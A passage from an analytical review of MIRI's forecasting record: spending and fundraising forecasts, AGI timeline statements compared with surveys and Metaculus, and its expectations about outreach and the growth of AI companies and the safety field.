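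All three spending forecasts for 2018 to 2020 were too low, by 31%, 26% and 13% of the point estimate. The 2018 forecast assumed that hiring would succeed, but MIRI exceeded it even though hiring was slow. In late 2017, donors had given far more than MIRI expected, and it used the money to run eight recruiting workshops, raise salaries, expand its internships and look for better offices. As a result, MIRI spent in 2018 roughly what it had forecast for 2019, though these may well have been good decisions.

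The 2019 comparison is slightly unfair, because MIRI's forecast left out one-off costs such as moving offices, while the tax figure includes all costs. But MIRI accepted that its spending had fallen outside the range. It attributed most of the 2020 overrun to the pandemic, when it paid to relocate staff and take precautions, expenses that no one could reasonably have budgeted for in December 2019.

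Even so, the ranges were probably too narrow. Bourgon estimated a range for each major category of spending and combined them in a model that treated the categories as independent. Suppose each of ten categories could be off by $100,000 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, many cancel out, and the total will typically be off by about $300,000. If they all go the same way, the total will be off by $1 million. MIRI's costs were likely to move together, since a good year for donations could bring more hires, higher salaries and larger offices at once. Bourgon pointed out in 2018 that the model assumed independence and ignored the effect of fundraising success on spending, but he used a similar model the next year.

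MIRI's range for 2020 was slightly narrower than its range for 2019 ($1.0 million against $1.1 million), although the budget was about 40% larger and spending in 2019 had fallen outside its range. For 2021, when its strategy was unsettled, MIRI widened the range to $1.5 million, and spending was near the middle.

MIRI did not attach percentages to these ranges, so it is hard to say how well calibrated they were. Two of the four held, which is the expected result if MIRI gave each range a 50% chance of holding. If it meant them as 90% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of four only about 5% of the time. Four ranges are too few to settle the matter, particularly since the period they covered included a pandemic.

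MIRI's point estimates of its spending were more accurate than a simple rule that each year's spending would equal the previous year's. From 2017 to 2021, the estimates were off by an average of $0.64 million, using the middle of the range for 2021, compared with $1.37 million for the rule. MIRI had a large advantage because it knew its own plans and controlled its own spending. It had the same advantage when it forecast its research, but benefited much less from it.

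MIRI also tended to underestimate its annual spending late in the year. It did so in 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2024, though the difference in 2019 was trivial. The worst estimate was in December 2024, when MIRI projected $5.6 million for the year and told donors that its expenses had been lower than expected. It spent about $0.9 million more than it had projected, so the 2023 figure of $6.88 million would have been a more accurate estimate. Different accounting methods probably do not explain the gap, because MIRI also ended the year with less money than it had projected. It expected $16 million in reserves, but its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) lists $14.8 million in cash and investments.

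The same update forecast spending of $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025, with a warning that hiring made this very uncertain. The forecast was again too low, as MIRI spent $7.66 million, according to its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*. A month before the year ended, MIRI had again underestimated its spending, at about $7.1 million.

### Fundraisers

In 2017 MIRI set three fundraising targets, the highest $1.25 million, and raised $2.5 million. The next year it raised $947,000, more than its main target of $500,000 but less than the $1.2 million it wanted for faster growth. In 2021, the year after it announced that its main programme had failed, it took in $25.6 million. Support on that scale let MIRI go without a formal fundraiser until 2025, when it sought $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025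 fundraiser* (2026) reported two further gifts, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

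## Expectations about AGI, the AI safety field and public opinion

MIRI's statements about AGI take much longer to check than its budgets, which it could compare with its accounts every year. None of the dates in those statements had passed by the end of 2024. For now, the best checks are to compare the statements with what other forecasters believed at the time and to see whether later evidence suggested that AGI would arrive earlier or later.

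### Statements about when AGI will arrive

In May 2013 several journalists were predicting that computers would match people within a few decades. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected it by 2040. Muehlhauser responded in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) by arguing for much wider uncertainty. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises Muehlhauser's reasons. He suspected that expert surveys reached too many optimists, and research on forecasting suggested that experts are bad at this kind of question. Other people extrapolated from improvements in computer hardware, but AI also needs software, which improves less smoothly. A social collapse could slow progress, and new incentives could speed it up.

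Muehlhauser concluded, "We can't be confident AI will come in the next 30 years." He thought no one could be confident that it would take more than a hundred years either, and that people who were sure of either claim were "pretending to know too much". Singularity Utopia's *Everything Free* (2013) quoted this two days later and complained that "100 years" always stays a hundred years away unless somebody writes down the date. It gave a firm deadline instead, predicting human-level AI by 2045.

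That same year, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Fallenstein and Mennen estimated the time until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. Such a sign might come well before the AI itself. They used a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, and assumed that the field was about 60 years old. In a simple version of such a model, the chance that the sign has still not appeared when the field is *t* years old is 60/*t*. That chance falls to one half at 120 years, so the median wait is another 60 years, until about 2073. The chance of a clear sign by 2023 is 14%. Because the formula depends only on the age of the field, a discovery would not change the estimate unless it counted as the sign itself.

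In its September 2016 fundraiser, MIRI wrote that smarter-than-human AI "could be 15 years away, or 150 years". By April 2017 its senior staff had begun to lean towards earlier dates. MIRI reported that its researchers still disagreed, and that collectively they assigned "medium-to-high probability" to AGI not arriving by, for example, 2035. But on average they thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

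MIRI gave four main reasons. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably take it up. AGI had become a respectable subject and the stated goal of leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI. The research groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go without any new conceptual breakthrough, so MIRI lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AGI would need. According to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, AI researchers in 2014 tended to expect that beating the best humans at Go would take about ten years, but it took less than two.

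In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it "a very live possibility" that AGI was only a few years away, and said that a wait of 30 years or more no longer seemed likely. It also published the results of an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most answered fewer than 10 years, and one answered 52.

| Statement | What it concerns | Dates implied | Verdict |
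|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Human-level AI | Not surely before 2043, not surely after 2113 | Too vague to score |
| 2013 model | A clear sign that human-level AI is near | Median about 2073 | Still open |
| September 2016 | Smarter-than-human AI | 2031 or 2166 | Too vague to score |
| April 2017 | AGI | Medium-to-high chance of none by 2035 | Still open, but vague |
| Autumn 2023 poll | AGI as Metaculus defines it | Median 2032, mean 2038 | Still open |

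### How to read the 2023 poll

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. The mean is their sum divided by the number of people, so one very late answer can raise it a lot. If five people answer 5, 7, 9, 10 and 52 years, the median is 9 and the mean is 16.6. If the last person answers 20 instead, the mean falls to 10.2 but the median stays at 9. Open Philanthropy cited an expert survey in which the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050 and the mean was 2072.

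The researcher who said 52 years may not explain the whole difference in MIRI's poll. If ten people took part, the other nine averaged about 10.4 years. If twenty did, the other nineteen averaged about 12.6, so several of them must also have expected a fairly long wait. MIRI didn't publish the number of people, their individual answers or how unsure each of them was. A person whose best guess is nine years might still think thirty quite possible.

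MIRI defined AGI for the poll by linking to a question on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. It was most likely the harder of the site's two main AGI questions, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). According to Transpolitica, this question sets four requirements:

- passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the machine and try hard to unmask it
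- assembling a model Ferrari, or something equivalent, by following instructions written for people
- scoring at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad test of expert knowledge
- solving at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each

These requirements are concrete enough to settle most arguments, but they match the usual idea of AGI only loosely. A system could meet all four and still be unable to plan and carry out a long project, while one that could do most office work would fail if it couldn't assemble a model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore make the poll's prediction look too early even if AI had transformed the economy by 2032.

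### Comparison with other forecasters

In surveys from around the time of Muehlhauser's post, AI researchers gave median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* found that recent surveys clustered between 2040 and 2050. Muehlhauser's range extended much later, since he would not rule out a date after 2113. That caution looks excessive now, though it was easier to defend in 2013, before anyone had built anything like today's language models.

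It is less clear whether MIRI was ahead of the experts in 2017. It had moved towards earlier dates before large language models gave others a reason to. MIRI also wrote in a footnote about AlphaGo that existing techniques met surprisingly few obstacles when researchers scaled them up to a task as hard as professional Go, and that observation has held up. But many AI researchers already took early dates seriously. As Slate Star Codex pointed out, half of those in a survey published that year saw at least a 10% chance of above-human-level AI within ten years. MIRI never said what probability its own staff gave to AGI by 2027, or even by 2035, so nobody can tell whether they thought early dates were more likely than the surveyed researchers did.

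By 2023, MIRI expected AGI much sooner than AI researchers did. The median in MIRI's poll was nine years. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from about the same time, the median wait for an even chance of AGI was 23 or 92 years, depending on how the question was phrased. The definitions differed from MIRI's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Since then, events have mostly supported the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

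Some of MIRI's own staff had also expected slower progress. In the 2024 update, MIRI said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, even though MIRI "already had short timelines". The two models made it seem more plausible to some that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Their surprise suggests that the move in 2017 had not gone far enough.

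### Where the open forecasts stand in December 2026

The date in the 2017 statement is still more than eight years away. In a listing from the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed the harder AGI question as unresolved, with a median date of 8 November 2030. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036, with roughly a quarter of the probability after that, which implies that the site's users saw only a little over a one-in-four chance of no AGI by 2035. If they are right, "medium-to-high" was too cautious, but it was not clearly wrong, because a single outcome can neither confirm nor refute a forecast of about 50%.

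The staff poll looks better so far. Its median falls in autumn 2032, about two years after the Metaculus median. In June 2022 Metaculus users' average forecast for the same question was April 2038, and by February 2025 their median was April 2030. The median has since moved seven months later, although most forecasters were underestimating AI in that period. The question's model car requirement may be part of the reason.

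Agreement with Metaculus is weak evidence, though, because its users read the same news as MIRI's staff and both could be wrong together. Metaculus users have been too early before, on the site's easier AGI question, whose criteria include a good score on a school mathematics exam and skill at an old Atari game. The Decoder once reported a forecast of January 2026 for that question. That date has passed, and the median is now September 2027.

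Other forecasters still disagree by decades. Lee (2026) compared several recent predictions in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich forecast AGI for 2027 in his annual *State of AI Report* but didn't define it, so Lee doubted that anyone could grade the forecast properly. The LEAP panel, a group of experts and skilled forecasters, gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Neither MIRI's poll nor its 2017 statement can be scored yet.

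### Whether the timing could have been known

MIRI can fairly claim that it treated AGI as a serious near-term possibility earlier than most institutions, and that it changed its research and later its whole strategy as a result. But most of what it published about timing before 2023 could hardly have turned out wrong. Its statements in the 2016 fundraiser, for example, would be consistent with AGI arriving in either 2031 or 2166. A statement that researchers find a date "moderately" more likely than before is also hard to test when their earlier estimate is unknown.

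In 1996, four years before he founded MIRI, Yudkowsky published a calculation, based on hardware trends, that pointed to a singularity in 2021. By 2017 he thought such precision was impossible. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published that year, he argued that people would probably remain about as uncertain as they were then until very shortly before AGI arrived. Nobody knows how many more insights AGI requires, he reasoned, so nobody will know how many remain after the next breakthrough. He concluded that people who wait for certainty will act too late to help much. MIRI quoted the essay's central passage in its newsletter.

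This is a good reply to anyone who demands a date before taking precautions, but a weaker one to anyone who asks for probabilities, because a forecaster can be very unsure and still give numbers. Fallenstein and Mennen gave numbers in 2013, and MIRI's researchers did in 2023. Muehlhauser had himself recommended making quantitative predictions and looking for concrete signposts as ways to improve.

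Signposts can also test a forecaster's judgement long before AGI arrives. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who helped run surveys of machine learning researchers suggested asking them what they were confident AI would not achieve within a given number of years. AI researchers had already made dated forecasts for narrower tasks, such as winning particular games. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked these forecasts and found that six milestones had come earlier than the experts expected and six later. MIRI published nothing similar, so outsiders could not tell whether its staff understood the pace of AI better than anyone else.

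MIRI's views also changed more than the essay would suggest. In 2016 it would not say whether AGI was 15 or 150 years away, but by the end of 2023 it thought AGI was unlikely to take even 30 years. GPT-4 was not the last breakthrough, but it and its predecessors had narrowed the range a great deal. MIRI's language still remained cautious. *The Problem*, written after the period of this review, said that recent progress seemed to have brought AI that can do anything a human can "within reach", and that MIRI would be "uncomfortable ruling out" a very early arrival. These statements are sensible, but almost any outcome would be consistent with them.

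### Public outreach

In 2013 MIRI gave two reasons for spending much less on outreach. It was "not clear" that more outreach would have high value, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were taking it up. MIRI thought it could not match the prestige of either university.

The first claim is too vague to score. The expectation about the universities was partly met. Bostrom, who worked at FHI, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and MIRI produced a reading guide to it. But outreach from MIRI was still needed, and by the time FHI closed in April 2024, MIRI had made communications and policy its priorities.

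Prestige also mattered less than MIRI had thought. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. He and his colleagues had been surprised that many non-specialists reacted so reasonably when they first heard about the risk. Later that year, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened the forum for which Bourgon wrote his statement by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI would not have predicted that level of interest at the start of the year.

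MIRI evidently underestimated the public and policymakers, and by its own account its expectation was wrong. It had not published the expectation beforehand, so nobody can say how large the error was. But an organisation has little reason to invent such a mistake, especially one that casts doubt on ten years of its strategy.

This doesn't show that MIRI should have kept up its outreach after 2013. The same arguments might have failed in 2015, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 let millions of people try a capable AI for themselves and before warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the subject authority. Still, MIRI had mostly spoken to technical audiences in the years between, so it had little evidence about how anyone else would respond. Its evidence in 2024 was also rather thin, since it had no opinion polls and relied on the reception of a few interviews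 and articles and on what its staff saw in Washington.

MIRI's communications manager then wrote in MIRI (2024) that several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and stay within the range of respectable opinion, and that it would not follow their advice. One reader of the January update worried that if the field seemed to make progress in the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI might lose so much credibility for saying alignment is hard that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another reader replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it proved wrong.

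### New companies and safety researchers

In 2017 MIRI reasoned that if AGI came soon, fewer important new players would have time to enter the field, and the existing ones would have more influence. It therefore put more effort into its relationships with groups such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The logic is sound, but MIRI gave no number, so the statement is too vague to score.

The prediction was misleading about the next few years. Anthropic began in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot followed in 2023. By 2023 MIRI itself considered it significant that the head of Anthropic had signed a public statement on extinction risk alongside the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind. MIRI was more accurate about existing players, because OpenAI and DeepMind remained among the leaders. Its practical conclusion was also better than the prediction, since people from existing groups started some of the new ones,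 including Anthropic, whose founders had worked at OpenAI.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky, and MIRI (2014) published the conversation. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI safety on its own, and that he didn't particularly expect this to change. Muehlhauser said that MIRI needed to start making technical progress "since no one else will". Both were giving their own views, but these views help explain why MIRI did mathematics.

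Muehlhauser's prediction proved wrong within a few years. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and MIRI responded by spending less time on general outreach to AI researchers and more on working with people it knew at the large laboratories. By 2017 it was collaborating with DeepMind on a research project. In 2021 and 2022 it helped set up a shared workspace for other safety groups, including Redwood Research, and often advised engineers and researchers to apply there instead of to MIRI.

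Yudkowsky's prediction is harder to judge because it was about whether the field would handle the problem, not whether it would grow. The field was still tiny in 2024 if we count only work on what MIRI regards as the central difficulties. By the more ordinary measure of how many people are paid to make AI safer, it had grown far beyond what MIRI's leaders expected in 2013.
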